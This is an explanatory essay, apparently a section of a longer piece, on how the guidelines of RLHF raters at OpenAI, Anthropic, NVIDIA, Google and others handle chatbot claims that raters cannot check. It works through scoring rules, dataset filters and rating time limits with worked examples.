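If the rater thinks a confident wrong answer is much worse than the others and gives it −4 points instead of 0, the order of the outcomes is unchanged, but a confident answer now earns an average of 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 4, points. It scores higher than the hedged answer only if *p* is above five sixths, or about 83 percent. Between one half and five sixths, the hedged answer is best. For a claim that seems 70 percent likely to be right, a rater who gives confident wrong answers 0 points would therefore choose the confident answer, and one who gives them −4 would choose the hedged answer,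 though both would be following OpenAI's ranking.

OpenAI published the order without assigning points. It added that the model should adjust its confidence and hedging when a wrong answer could cause serious harm, which amounts to a bigger penalty for a confident mistake in those cases.

The probability is also only the rater's guess. If a smoothly written claim seems 90 percent likely to be right, both scoring systems favour stating it confidently, whatever its actual probability.

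Raters who use these rules may also misapply them, because OpenAI wrote them for a model that is unsure of its own answer, and a rater may be unsure when the model has good reason to be confident. For example, a chatbot might correctly and confidently name the architect of an obscure railway station. A rater who has never heard of the station might think the answer should have been hedged and mark it down, even though a confident, correct answer is the best outcome on the list.

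### What the later versions add

The October 2025 version covers uncertainty in much more detail. OpenAI explains that the ranking is no reason for the model to avoid expressing doubt. As a rule of thumb, the model should mention its uncertainty if that would, or should, affect what the user does. It should be more explicit when its uncertainty is greater and when a mistake could do more damage. It should normally use everyday language rather than percentages.

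OpenAI also lists causes of uncertainty, including outdated information, predictions, and questions that have no definitive answer because of "the nature of the world", such as those about private information or what would have happened if history had gone differently. The baker's left hand presumably belongs with the questions that have no definitive answer.

In one example, a user asks how many species of megafauna (very large animals) went extinct in the last ice age. "Over 100" and "100-150" are both acceptable, but "127" is a violation. A rater with no special knowledge could apply this rule, because it requires knowing only that scientists have estimates and not an exact count. Google's raters give a low rating to a vague answer about Novak Djokovic's fastest serve, but in that case an exact figure exists.

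Another example, under the heading "Asking for information that is hard to verify", comes close to being a rule for uncheckable claims. A user asks why one company wants to buy another. The good answer describes what reports suggest, adds some possible reasons, and points out that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI rejects both an answer that states the reason as a fact and one that says only that the matter is speculation.

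This is more practical than the warning about questionable authenticity. A rater who doesn't know the buyer's motives can still see whether an answer separates reports from guesses and mentions the lack of confirmation. But the rater still has to search for the reports, because "There are reports suggesting" is a factual claim, and a chatbot can invent reports as easily as motives.

The advice on uncertainty is also fairly easy to override. OpenAI classifies it as a "guideline", so the model can set it aside if the context suggests that the user wants something else. Truthfulness has stronger protection because, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it is a default that only an explicit instruction can override.

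OpenAI updated the document on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The update clarifies how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". InstructGPT's raters had an instruction about false premises four years earlier, in the example about Hillary Clinton.

### Do raters still use it?

OpenAI's recent descriptions of the Model Spec don't settle this. In 2024, OpenAI was working on ways for models to learn directly from the document, which could reduce the need for raters to apply it. By October 2025, it described everything after the overview as direct instructions to the model.

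In March 2026, OpenAI described the Model Spec's primary audience as human, and named employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers, but not data labelers. OpenAI uses the document for training, evaluation and governance, and deliberately leaves out most details of how the training works. Guo and Wolfe (2026) released a set of tests that measure how well models follow the Model Spec.

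People still rate OpenAI's answers, if 404 Media's report about its AI trainers is correct. They may work from the Model Spec, private instructions based on it, or something else. Private instructions seem most likely, because Lambert says such guidelines cover many details and corner cases, while OpenAI deliberately includes few examples in the Model Spec. Those instructions might explain how to handle the claim about the squirrels, but the public Model Spec doesn't settle it.

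## Open preference datasets: from personal judgement to detailed scales

Outsiders can't read whatever instructions OpenAI's raters use today, but some companies, researchers and volunteers publish their preference data and the rules their raters followed. Anyone can train a reward model on these datasets, so a gap in one guideline can affect many chatbots.

### The early datasets

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, released one of the first open preference datasets, HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with a model about any subject they liked and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two answers.

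The GitHub user jareddk posted the short version of the instructions in *Train an AI Assistant to Be Helpful and Honest*. Anthropic warned raters that the AI might make up information and web addresses, and asked them to fact-check it "if you can". Raters who were unsure which answer to choose could click a smaller button.

A longer version of the guidelines was stricter. It told raters to check claims about anything specific, be suspicious of statistics, and distrust every web link, because the model had no internet access. In one example, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. Anthropic calls it "a terrible response" if the model answers "$317" for a flight on 8 October. In the best response, the model says it can't look up prices and gives a rough estimate of a few hundred dollars. Saying only "I can't do internet searches" is good but less helpful.

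A rater can reject the $317 fare without knowing the real one, as long as they know the model had no way to look it up. The same reasoning works for today's weather or a claim to have asked a colleague. It doesn't work for the claim that squirrels give up after eleven failed attempts, because that could have been in the model's training data. It is also less reliable now that many chatbots can search the web.

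Anthropic didn't expect its raters to do much fact-checking, and the raters often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have tested in seconds. The pay may have contributed, since about 80 percent of the data came from workers who earned a fixed amount per task and so had a reason to hurry. Anthropic chose its regular raters mainly for the variety and sophistication of their conversations. Raters and researchers agreed on only about 63 percent of choices.

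Anthropic trained the reward model without the comparisons in which raters had expressed the weakest possible preference, which removed some of the doubtful choices. It gave all the other comparisons equal weight.

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, had a much clearer rule for doubtful claims, but only for one of its tasks. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers contributed to about 161,000 messages in 35 languages. They wrote the users' questions and most of the chatbot's replies, then rated one another's work.

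LAION, which hosts the project, says in its *Guidelines* that volunteers who score a single reply should research whether it is accurate and skip it if they remain unsure. Its page for that task, *Classifying an assistant reply*, has the same rule.

LAION's *Ranking assistant replies* page has no such rule, although reward models normally learn from rankings. Volunteers should instead rank a reply that admits to not knowing the answer below correct replies and above incorrect ones. As with the ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec, the rater still has to guess whether a doubtful claim belongs above or below "I don't know".

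Hugging Face's instructions from June 2023 are far less demanding. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, asks raters to indicate on a scale from 1 to 8 which answer "you personally find more useful". Raters who don't know the subject should do "some light research" or may skip the task. His example is a rater who has never heard of Harry Potter. Most people know what a squirrel is, so they would have no reason to skip the question about the bird feeder.

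Lambert leaves out InstructGPT's definition of truthful answers. He lists two common reasons why an answer may be unhelpful: the chatbot only promises to do the task, or it starts writing both sides of a conversation. Neither concerns false statements, so a rater who followed these instructions exactly could choose the answer with the eleven attempts only because it was nicer to read.

### HelpSteer3-Preference

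The chip maker NVIDIA gave the raters for its dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) several pages of rules. The dataset contains 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, with three to five raters for each comparison. Almost half cover general questions. The others are about science and mathematics (STEM) or programming, or are in languages other than English. Raters of STEM answers needed a degree in a relevant subject, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers.

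For each task, the rater goes through these steps:

1. Flag the task if it belongs to one of the excluded types, in which case no rating follows.
2. Score each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness.
3. Explain each helpfulness score in 2 to 10 sentences.
4. Choose the better answer, decide how much better it is, and justify the choice in a sentence or two.

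Raters may search the web at any point. Wang and colleagues write that they encourage this, but the guideline only says that raters "may" search. It sets no minimum effort and has no rule for a search that finds nothing. It also limits raters to sources that are free to read, which excludes the expensive safety standard for ski lifts and many scientific articles, although a rater with a relevant degree may already know the answer.

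Raters may not use AI tools, and the two contractors that supplied the raters took measures to enforce this. Wang and colleagues wanted human judgement because datasets rated by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, can be no more accurate than GPT-4 itself, and because GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers. But the ban also removes a fast way to find evidence, so a rater who meets an unfamiliar claim has to find the time to look it up or rely on an impression.

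### Questions that raters never rate

Some of the flags remove claims that would be hard to check, though this doesn't seem to be their purpose. Raters must flag questions that require knowledge from after July 2024, such as which country won the most gold medals at that year's Olympics. A rater could look that up in seconds, but the models that wrote the answers presumably couldn't have known it. None of the flags would apply to a question about which hand the village baker used in 1790, even though nobody can answer it.

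Raters must also flag requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. Google and OpenAI gave their raters stricter rules for these subjects, whereas NVIDIA left the questions out.

As a result, none of these raters had to guess whether a dosage in medical advice was right. But a developer might train a reward model on this dataset and then use it for a chatbot that gives medical advice. The reward model would have to score that advice using what it learned from comparisons about football and bird feeders.

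### Scoring correctness

The correctness scale also covers completeness, and its five levels are as follows:

| Score | What the answer is like |
|---|---|
| 5 | Completely correct, with no necessary detail missing and nothing false, misleading or made up |
| 4 | Mostly correct, with a little information missing but nothing misleading or made up |
| 3 | A mix of correct and incorrect information, possibly with minor made-up content |
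| 2 | Some correct elements, but mostly wrong or incomplete |
| 1 | Completely wrong or irrelevant |

A rater scoring the longer squirrel answer may find no evidence for or against the claim about eleven attempts. If the claim is true and everything else is correct, the answer deserves a 5 on the five-point scale. If the chatbot invented it, the answer deserves a 3, because the guideline rules out made-up content at level 4 as well.

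A rater in doubt might give a 4 as a compromise. Anyone who later used the data would then think the answer was accurate but slightly incomplete.

Raters also tick boxes for specific faults. The boxes under correctness are for incorrect information, missing key information, a missed requirement, an unwarranted refusal, and information that was out of date as of July 2024. There is no box for "could not verify". An empty box for incorrect information could mean that the rater checked every claim and found no error, or that the rater checked nothing.

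The guideline is much better on outdated information. Asked how many times Spain has won the European football championship, a chatbot might list three victories and miss the one in July 2024. Raters then tick the box and lower the score, but if the chatbot gives the date up to which its list is correct, they only tick the box. A chatbot can also decline to say who won in 2024, without penalty, if it correctly explains that its knowledge ends earlier. Raters can apply these rules confidently because, unlike in the squirrel example, they know the right answer and can see whether the chatbot was open about its limits.

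### Choosing the better answer

Wang and colleagues tell raters to base their final choice on overall helpfulness first, then correctness, clarity, length and complexity of language, in that order. Within correctness, raters first consider whether an answer follows the user's instructions and then whether it is factually accurate. Length and complexity normally matter only as tie-breakers.

Factual accuracy matters more than this suggests, because the overall helpfulness score is supposed to take all the other scores into account. But there is no formula for combining them, so one rater might take two points off the overall score for a doubtful statistic, and another might take off none.

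An example about the 2024 European Championship final shows how to weigh errors. Spain beat England in Berlin on 14 July. A user asks two chatbots who won. One names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets both right but names England. Raters should prefer the first answer, despite its two errors, because the user wanted to know the winner.

That is sensible, but it also means that small inventions carry little penalty. The user with the bird feeder wanted to know how to keep squirrels away, so the number of failed attempts is a side issue, like the city in the football example. A rater who followed this reasoning would have little reason to spend five minutes checking that number. Chatbots can add many such details to an answer whose main point is right.

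One tie-breaker works in the opposite direction by having raters slightly prefer the shorter of two answers that seem equally good. The short squirrel answer would win if the rater saw no value in the extra sentence. Unlike the ties that InstructGPT's developers dropped, a slight preference in this dataset can count.

The rules for grading how much better one answer is than another favour things that raters can easily see. Raters should choose "much better" if one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, but also if there are "major differences in readability and formatting". A rater notices bad formatting at a glance but has to find a mistake before it can count. If the better-formatted answer contains a mistake that nobody looks for, it can still be rated "much better", the highest grade.

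"Slightly better" covers minor differences and matters of taste, so it doesn't show whether the rater was unsure. Anthropic's raters, by contrast, knew they could use a smaller button to express doubt. Wang and colleagues found that raters hired through the contractor Scale AI mostly chose "better" for one response or the other, while the other contractor's raters gave more cautious judgements. They suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, although easier questions could also explain the difference. Either way, a strong preference doesn't necessarily mean that the rater had strong evidence.

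### Questions without a definite answer

When a question has a false premise, is ambiguous, or "cannot be answered definitively", raters should generally prefer an answer that addresses the problem. This instruction comes closest to a rule for uncheckable claims. If one chatbot states that the baker was left-handed and another explains that no record of this exists, raters should prefer the second answer.

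But the rater first has to recognise that the question has no definite answer. A search that finds nothing about the baker doesn't prove that nobody wrote about his hands. The rater may know too little about village archives to tell, and might tick the box for an unwarranted refusal because the second chatbot didn't give the user what they asked for.

Raters have a better chance with general questions. Most people can tell that nobody knows what would have happened if Napoleon had won at Waterloo, so they can easily recognise an answer that admits this. For small factual details, how well the rule works depends on how well the rater knows which facts people have recorded.

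### What raters write about their choices

The written explanations could have shown how raters dealt with claims they could not check. But Wang and colleagues told raters to leave out the links they had used for fact-checking, and mentioned no other place to put them. They also told raters to avoid phrases like "I think that" and to begin with a fixed formula such as "The response is mostly helpful."

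The ban on links probably helps keep the text uniform, but it makes the ratings harder to audit. If a rater writes that an answer is accurate, a reader can't see whether the rater relied on an encyclopedia, a blog or no source at all. A rater could still write "No source confirms the number of attempts", although the guideline has no instruction to do so.

Wang and colleagues searched the short justifications for words associated with each scale. Words for correctness appeared in 49.4 percent of the justifications overall and in 62.4 percent of those about STEM. Words for clarity and structure appeared in 49.5 percent overall, and words about length in 31.2 percent.

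Raters of STEM answers mention correctness more often, but the figures are a poor measure of fact-checking. The list of words counted as mentions of correctness includes "missing", "complete" and "information", so a complaint that an answer left out a step counts too. A rater can also write "accurate" without checking anything. Wang and colleagues note that their method also misses many relevant justifications because it looks only for common words.

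### Outvoting the rater who found the error

After collecting the ratings, the team filtered them. The scale runs from −3, if the first answer is much better, to +3, if the second is much better, and has no zero. The filter works as follows:

1. If any rater marked both answers as invalid, delete the comparison.
2. Keep the three ratings that are closest to one another and drop the rest.
3. If even those three are more than two points apart, delete the comparison.
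4. Otherwise, average the three and round to the nearest whole number.

In an invented example, a user asks two chatbots how to remove a wine stain from a marble tabletop. The first suggests a paste of baking soda and water in one plain sentence. The second gives neat, numbered instructions for soaking the stain in vinegar. Four of the five raters like the second answer and don't look anything up. The fifth checks and learns that vinegar eats into marble.

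Their ratings are +2, +2, +2, +1 and −3. The filter keeps the three ratings of +2 and drops the other two, so the comparison gets a final rating of +2 and the only rater who found the error has no influence on the result. A plain average of all five would have been 0.8, which rounds to +1 and still favours the vinegar, but less strongly.

Two careful raters wouldn't have changed the final rating either. With ratings of +2, +2, +1, −3 and −3, the filter keeps the three positive ones, which average 1.67, and the final rating is again +2.

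With only three raters, the filter has no spare ratings to drop. If they give +2, +2 and −3, the ratings are five points apart, so the team deletes the comparison and the reward model never learns from it to recommend vinegar. One careful rater among three can therefore keep a bad comparison out of the training data, but with four or five raters the filter can drop that person's rating and keep the comparison.

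The filter is useful because a lone −3 may come from someone who mixed up the two answers or clicked at random, which is bound to happen with more than 6,400 raters. If most raters check the claim about vinegar, the filter also removes those who didn't. But it compares only numbers, so it ignores the fifth rater's justification, which clearly shows that this rater had a reason.

### High agreement after filtering

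Wang and colleagues report an agreement of 0.890 on a measure called quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 again means perfect agreement. It takes the difference between two ratings and squares it, so that large disagreements count much more than small ones:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between ratings of the same comparison) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

For the marble tabletop, the squared difference between +2 and +1 is 1, and between +2 and −3 it is 25. The five ratings form ten pairs, with an average squared difference of 9.4. Filtering leaves only the three ratings of +2, so the average falls to 0. The filter removes the one rater who found the error and one of the four who missed it.

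By a rough calculation, the filter also guarantees a fairly high kappa for the whole dataset. The three remaining ratings can differ by at most two points, so their average squared difference is at most 8/3, or about 2.67. The final ratings have a standard deviation of 1.95, so two ratings picked at random would have an average squared difference of about 2 × 1.95², or 7.6. Even if raters had disagreed as much as the filter allows on every comparison, kappa would have been about 1 − 2.67/7.6, or 0.65.

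The reported figure is well above that, so the remaining raters agreed closely. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control. They present the figure as a sign of reliability, meaning that raters judged alike, but as with InstructGPT's raters, agreement doesn't show that they judged correctly.

Tests with known answers give better evidence of accuracy. The team's reward models chose the right answer 82.4 percent of the time on RM-Bench, where some wrong answers differ from the right ones by only a few words. They scored 73.7 percent on JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Random guessing would score 50 percent on either test, and the best earlier reward models scored about 10 points lower than the team's.

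The models therefore seem to have learned something about correctness from the ratings, or at least learned to use information they already had. But neither test shows which answer a reward model scores higher when the truth is unknown, as in the squirrel example.

### Letting AI check first

NVIDIA's raters had to work without AI, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made it part of the process in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Their team at Skywork AI collected 40 million comparisons from existing public datasets and tried to find out which were right.

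Language models first sorted the comparisons by whether the choice was objective or a matter of taste and by how controversial it was, and wrote a short guideline for each one. For objective comparisons, a language model also labelled each answer correct or incorrect before a person saw it. A human rater then read the answers and made the final decision. Raters could consult chatbots but not rely on them completely, and they had to use a search engine whenever the task involved fact-checking.

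If a rater couldn't tell which answer was better, the team discarded the comparison. The team also found many comparisons in which the two answers barely differed, so it gave priority to objective ones with little controversy.

In the marble tabletop example, either the language model or the compulsory search would probably have revealed the problem with the vinegar. The claim about the squirrels is harder to check. A rater who realised that the choice depended on the eleven attempts could have had the comparison discarded, but one who thought the longer answer was better regardless would have had no reason to do so, and the claim would have gone into the training data unchecked.

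Each comparison took a rater between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* put the cost of checking a single claim from scratch at about $7.50, so either the searches must have been brief or the language models must have done most of the checking.

To find out which way of working was best, Liu and colleagues repeated the ratings in several ways and compared them with the original human labels:

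| Method | Agreement on objective comparisons | Agreement on subjective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human guidance and similar examples that people had labelled | 93% | 84% |

People without AI did better than AI alone, and the two together did better than either. AI helped more on objective comparisons, where there is more to look up. However, the raters who produced the original labels had also used AI tools, which puts people without them at a disadvantage in this comparison. If a chatbot misled one of the original raters, a method that used similar chatbots could repeat the error and be scored as correct.

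People fully checked fewer than 500,000 comparisons. Most of the 26 million comparisons in the final training set came from a second stage with no human raters, where reward models and language models decided what to keep or correct. So for most of the data, a model judged doubtful claims, guided by what people had decided in other cases.

One of the resulting reward models, built on Meta's Llama 3.1, scored 92.8 percent on RM-Bench and 80.0 percent on JudgeBench, well above NVIDIA's results. Another of the same size, built on Alibaba's Qwen3, scored 82.6 and 73.4 percent, about the same as NVIDIA's. The starting model therefore mattered a lot, and the dataset was also hundreds of times larger than NVIDIA's, so the careful checking can't be the only reason for the higher scores. But when the team added 12 million unchecked comparisons to its starting data in an earlier experiment, performance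 hardly improved.

Discarding comparisons that raters cannot decide is better than training on their guesses. But the reward model will still have to score chatbot answers containing claims that nobody can check. If all comparisons involving such claims are discarded, it will have no examples of a rater preferring an answer that leaves out a doubtful detail or states that evidence is missing.

### Rating whole research reports

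Raters now also compare much longer texts. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) publishes a guideline for comparing "deep research" reports, which AI systems write after searching through many sources. Sixteen raters compared pairs of reports, and at least three judged each pair. They had to choose one report, with no ties allowed, and give their main reason in one to three sentences.

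Raters could also record their confidence as low, medium or high, though this was optional. HelpSteer3-Preference gives raters no such way to express doubt. The researchers used the confidence ratings only to select pairs for another round of rating, then settled each pair by majority vote. If the first rater was unsure because evidence was missing, another rater will have the same difficulty, and the vote will still produce a winner.

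The researchers encouraged raters to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair and had pairs rated again if someone took less than three. This is much longer than the 10 seconds that some of Skywork's ratings took. But if each report in a pair contained 40 factual claims, a rater who used the full 15 minutes would have about 11 seconds to read and check each one.

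## Google's chatbot raters: quick searches and the end of the skip rule

The raters who compared research reports had 10 to 15 minutes for each pair. In 2023, some of Google's chatbot raters had three minutes for each answer, and others had one. Unlike the instructions for search raters, theirs became known because raters showed them to journalists. The journalists chose which rules to quote and may have left others out.

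### Rating Bard from memory or a quick search

Google's first public chatbot was Bard, which the company later renamed Gemini. Contract workers who rated its answers shared their instructions with Bloomberg, which put them online with Alba (2023), *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*. Thousands of people did this work for outside companies such as Appen and Accenture, some for as little as $14 an hour.

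Google had the raters judge how helpful an answer was, using six-point guidelines that covered things like how specific, up to date and coherent it was. They also had to make sure the answer didn't contain "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information". They could base this on their "current knowledge or quick web search", and Google added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check."

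The word "or" means that raters who thought they knew the answer didn't have to search. Someone who believes that coughing can stop a heart attack wouldn't look it up and would pass an answer that repeated the myth. A quick search works well for claims about famous people and big events. If the search finds nothing, as it would for the left-handed baker, the rules Alba quotes don't cover the case, and a rater with a deadline probably won't flag the claim.

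Some raters had more material to check answers against. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes a task from the same documents in which raters received a question, the chatbot's answer, and a few AI-written sentences with their sources. Google warned them that answers might misrepresent the information or add things not in the evidence. A rater can catch both faults by reading the sources, without knowing the subject, although three minutes isn't long for that.

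### A wrong film date and a blood pressure drug

One of Google's examples for Bard's raters is an answer to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?" The chatbot mentions that he starred in the film *Moonwalker*, which it dates to 1983 instead of 1988. Google calls the date "verifiably incorrect" but minor in the context of the question.

This is a reasonable judgement of helpfulness, because someone who has never heard of Michael Jackson mainly needs to know that he was a singer. But as with NVIDIA's football example, raters have little reason to check a doubtful detail if even a wrong one lowers the rating so little.

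Alex Hanna, a former AI ethicist at Google, told Bloomberg that the example was troubling even though the error seemed small. She thought it would make chatbots even better at giving details that look correct but aren't. A precise year makes an answer look well researched. Whether she is right depends on how often raters let such details pass, which can't be determined from one example in a guideline.

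Another example concerns lisinopril, a medicine for high blood pressure. According to Alba, the example includes a discussion of evidence that a rater could use to work out the right doses. According to Popular Science, raters were asked to judge whether the doses Bard recommended were helpful and true.

A rater can find the usual dose of such a common medicine with a quick search. But the right dose also depends on the patient's kidneys and other medicines. An answer could give the usual dose correctly and not mention that some patients need less. A rater with no medical training would see that the number matched a reliable website and not realize that anything was missing.

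### Guessing against the clock

The raters complained mostly about time. Since January 2023, Google had told at least some of its raters to prioritize chatbot answers over search results, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, which summarizes a report by the news site Insider. The raters saw a request and two answers, and had between 60 seconds and several minutes to pick the better one. One described the problem as "Three hours of research to complete a 60-second task". Some told Insider that they guessed on technical or unfamiliar subjects because they couldn't research them in the time allowed.

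A preference comparison doesn't reveal this kind of guess, because a rater's click on an answer looks the same after a glance as after an hour of reading.

Six Google contract workers told Bloomberg their tasks had become more numerous and complex as Google tried to catch up with OpenAI. They had no special expertise but had to assess answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws. One of them, Ed Stackhouse of Appen, had written to Congress in May 2023 that the speed of the work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He also said an automated system flagged raters who took too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for reviewing its employees' performance.

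Raters also knew little about what their work was for. They told Bloomberg that they had never heard directly from Google about the chatbot tasks, didn't know where the answers came from or where their ratings went, and could reach the company only through a comment box on each task. This makes it harder to decide how much effort to put into checking a doubtful claim. Raters could safely ignore the dose of lisinopril if they knew that a task was only about tone, but might spend the whole three minutes on it if they knew that nobody else would check it.

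These accounts come from a few people with grievances, most of them anonymous, but workers in a larger survey described similar problems. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, not all of whom worked on Google's products. More than half of those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Among all respondents, 87 percent said they regularly received tasks for which they had too little training. A union helped run the survey and the sample is small, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

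### From "please skip" to "rate the parts you understand"

By late 2024, the outsourcing company GlobalLogic was supplying raters for Gemini. They judged responses on criteria that included truthfulness, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*. Google had told them to skip any request that called for "critical expertise" they lacked, for instance in coding or mathematics, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. A rater with no scientific background could therefore skip a specialised question about cardiology.

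In December 2024, GlobalLogic announced that Google had changed the rule. The news site TechCrunch saw the internal guidance, in which the new rule was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the subject.

Raters could still skip a task if it was missing essential material, such as the whole question or answer, or if it contained harmful content that they could assess only after signing a special consent form. Neither reason depends on whether the rater can tell if the answer is true.

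One rater objected that skipping was meant to "increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". That fairly describes the purpose of a skip rule, but skipping only improves accuracy if the company has a better-qualified rater and sends them the task. The Nation (2025) reported an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers from seven to ten contractors. Some of them probably know cardiology, though perhaps not enough of them to handle every question about it.

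The old rule had weaknesses too. It applied to whole requests that needed special expertise, but many uncheckable claims appear in answers to ordinary questions, like the one about the bird feeder. Raters also had to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. Someone who had read a few articles about heart disease might have felt qualified to rate an answer, while a nurse who knew how complicated the subject is might have skipped it.

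The new rule at least tells raters to write down that they don't know the subject. NVIDIA's form for HelpSteer3-Preference had no such instruction. The note's value depends on how Google uses it.

### What a partial rating measures

Suppose a user asks which medicines are dangerous for someone with a rare inherited heart rhythm disorder. One chatbot names them correctly in a dense paragraph. Another begins with a kind word about the diagnosis and gives a neat list under clear headings, but describes one of the dangerous medicines as safe.

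A rater with no medical training can tell that both answers are in good English and address the question, and that the second is friendlier and easier to read. But the rater doesn't understand the names of the medicines, which are what the user asked for. Under the new rule, the rater gives the second answer a higher rating and adds a note about having no medical knowledge.

This rating is a valid measure of presentation. If the form has separate scores for layout, tone and truthfulness, and Google ignores the truthfulness score whenever it finds such a note, the rule does no harm and Google learns something useful about layout that it would have missed if the rater had skipped the task.

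If the form also asks for an overall score, the rater can base it only on presentation, so it becomes a second presentation score. Google could discard that score because of the note, but then it would have paid for the task and learned no more about accuracy than it would have under the skip rule.

In a preference comparison, the rater chooses one whole answer over another, including what it says about medicines, and can't rate only a part. If the scale allows ties, the rater could declare one, but that would mean ignoring the parts they did understand.

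Partial ratings are much less of a problem for other questions. If someone asks for a polite email to a cardiologist, most of the answer's value is in its wording, which any fluent reader can judge. The rule works worst when the user wants a fact, a dose or a proof and the rater understands only how the answer is presented.

A careful rater can sometimes do better by looking for signs of reliability. For example, an answer that tells the patient to check each medicine with a pharmacist is safer than one that doesn't. But the rater is still judging how the answer is written, and a chatbot can add that advice to a wrong list of medicines as easily as to a right one.

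### Google's replies

Google responded in both 2023 and 2024. It told Bloomberg that it tests and trains its products rigorously, using processes developed over years to emphasize factuality and reduce bias. It suggested that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other qualities instead. It said that raters deliberately use a sliding scale because this gives more precise feedback for improving the models. It added that the ratings don't directly affect its models' output and are "by no means the only way we promote accuracy".

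In 2024, Google spokesperson Shira McNamara made a similar statement to TechCrunch, which Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) reprints. She said raters work on many products and give feedback on style and format as well as content. Their ratings don't directly affect Google's algorithms, she said, but "when taken in aggregate, are a helpful data point" for measuring how well its systems work. A Google spokesperson also told Engadget that the new rule wouldn't necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters would rate only the parts they understood and might, for example, point out formatting problems.

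Raters don't need medical expertise to judge a chatbot's tone and format, such as whether it is too chatty. But some of Google's raters also had to judge accuracy. The Bard instructions had them look for inaccurate information, and Gemini's raters assessed truthfulness.

Raters influence what a chatbot writes indirectly, though no single rating may change its answers. In RLHF, ratings are used to train a reward model, which is then used to train the chatbot. A company may also use some ratings only to compare one version of a chatbot with the next. Google said in 2023 that the feedback serves to improve the models, and a team that releases whichever version gets better ratings lets raters help decide what users read.

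If raters misread a question or click on the wrong answer, their mistakes point in different directions and mostly cancel out when the ratings are combined. A shared preference for neat lists doesn't cancel out, because it skews the ratings in the same direction.

Suppose Google compares an old version of Gemini with a new one that has a nicer layout but gets more medical facts wrong. Raters who can judge only the layout prefer the new version 65 percent of the time. With 20 independent ratings, the old version would win by chance about one time in 20. With 2,000, it would almost never win. The extra ratings make Google more certain about which version has the better layout, but anyone who treats the result as a measure of overall quality also becomes more certain that the worse version is better.

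Google pointed Engadget to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week. It tests whether answers are accurate "with respect to given inputs" and detailed enough to be satisfactory. This is useful for checking closed-domain tasks, but it wouldn't help with the heart patient, who supplied no document for the chatbot to base its answer on.

AI judges can check far more answers than people can, but they have similar weaknesses. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google published advice on auditing these judges in October 2026. Google warned that they may favour longer answers, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, and miss incorrect or unsafe content. The rater in the heart example made much the same mistakes while following the instructions.

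### OpenAI's and Mercor's raters

Raters at other companies have also described their instructions. In September 2026, 404 Media reported on Project Lily, in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. Among other things, they check that ChatGPT doesn't flatter users too much or present itself as human-like, both of which a rater can judge from the text alone.

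For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained further internal documents and spoke to three contractors on various OpenAI projects, some of which may involve more than ten thousand people. Contractors may not use AI for their work, and for those who review other contractors, the ban even covers the writing aid Grammarly and AI translation. One contractor said that using AI was "pretty much the one thing" that would get someone removed quickly.

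Like NVIDIA's ban on AI tools, this ban protects human judgement but makes unfamiliar claims slower to check. It may also lead OpenAI contractors to slow down, because reviewers treat very fast work as one sign of AI use. Stackhouse, by contrast, felt that Google's raters got into trouble for taking their time. Slower work isn't necessarily more careful, since a contractor could just wait before clicking.

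The reviewers must also decide whether a colleague used AI, which they cannot check. They may not use detection software, which the document calls unreliable, and must "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." The clues include repetitive words and AI-style punctuation, so the reviewers too end up judging by how a text sounds. People have lost their jobs over AI use, though at least one of them admitted to it.

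Instructions don't help if the rater has stopped caring. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. A deliberately bad rating does more damage than a random one, which mostly dilutes the data. But a rater has to recognise the worst answer to choose it, so on subjects this contractor doesn't know, the sabotage is probably guessing too.

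Mercor, which supplied two of the contractors Cox spoke to, has published a sample rating guideline, *Example RLHF guidelines*. Raters write a request on an assigned topic, rank the model's answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order", and explain the ranking in detail. InstructGPT's raters also put helpfulness first when they produced its training data.

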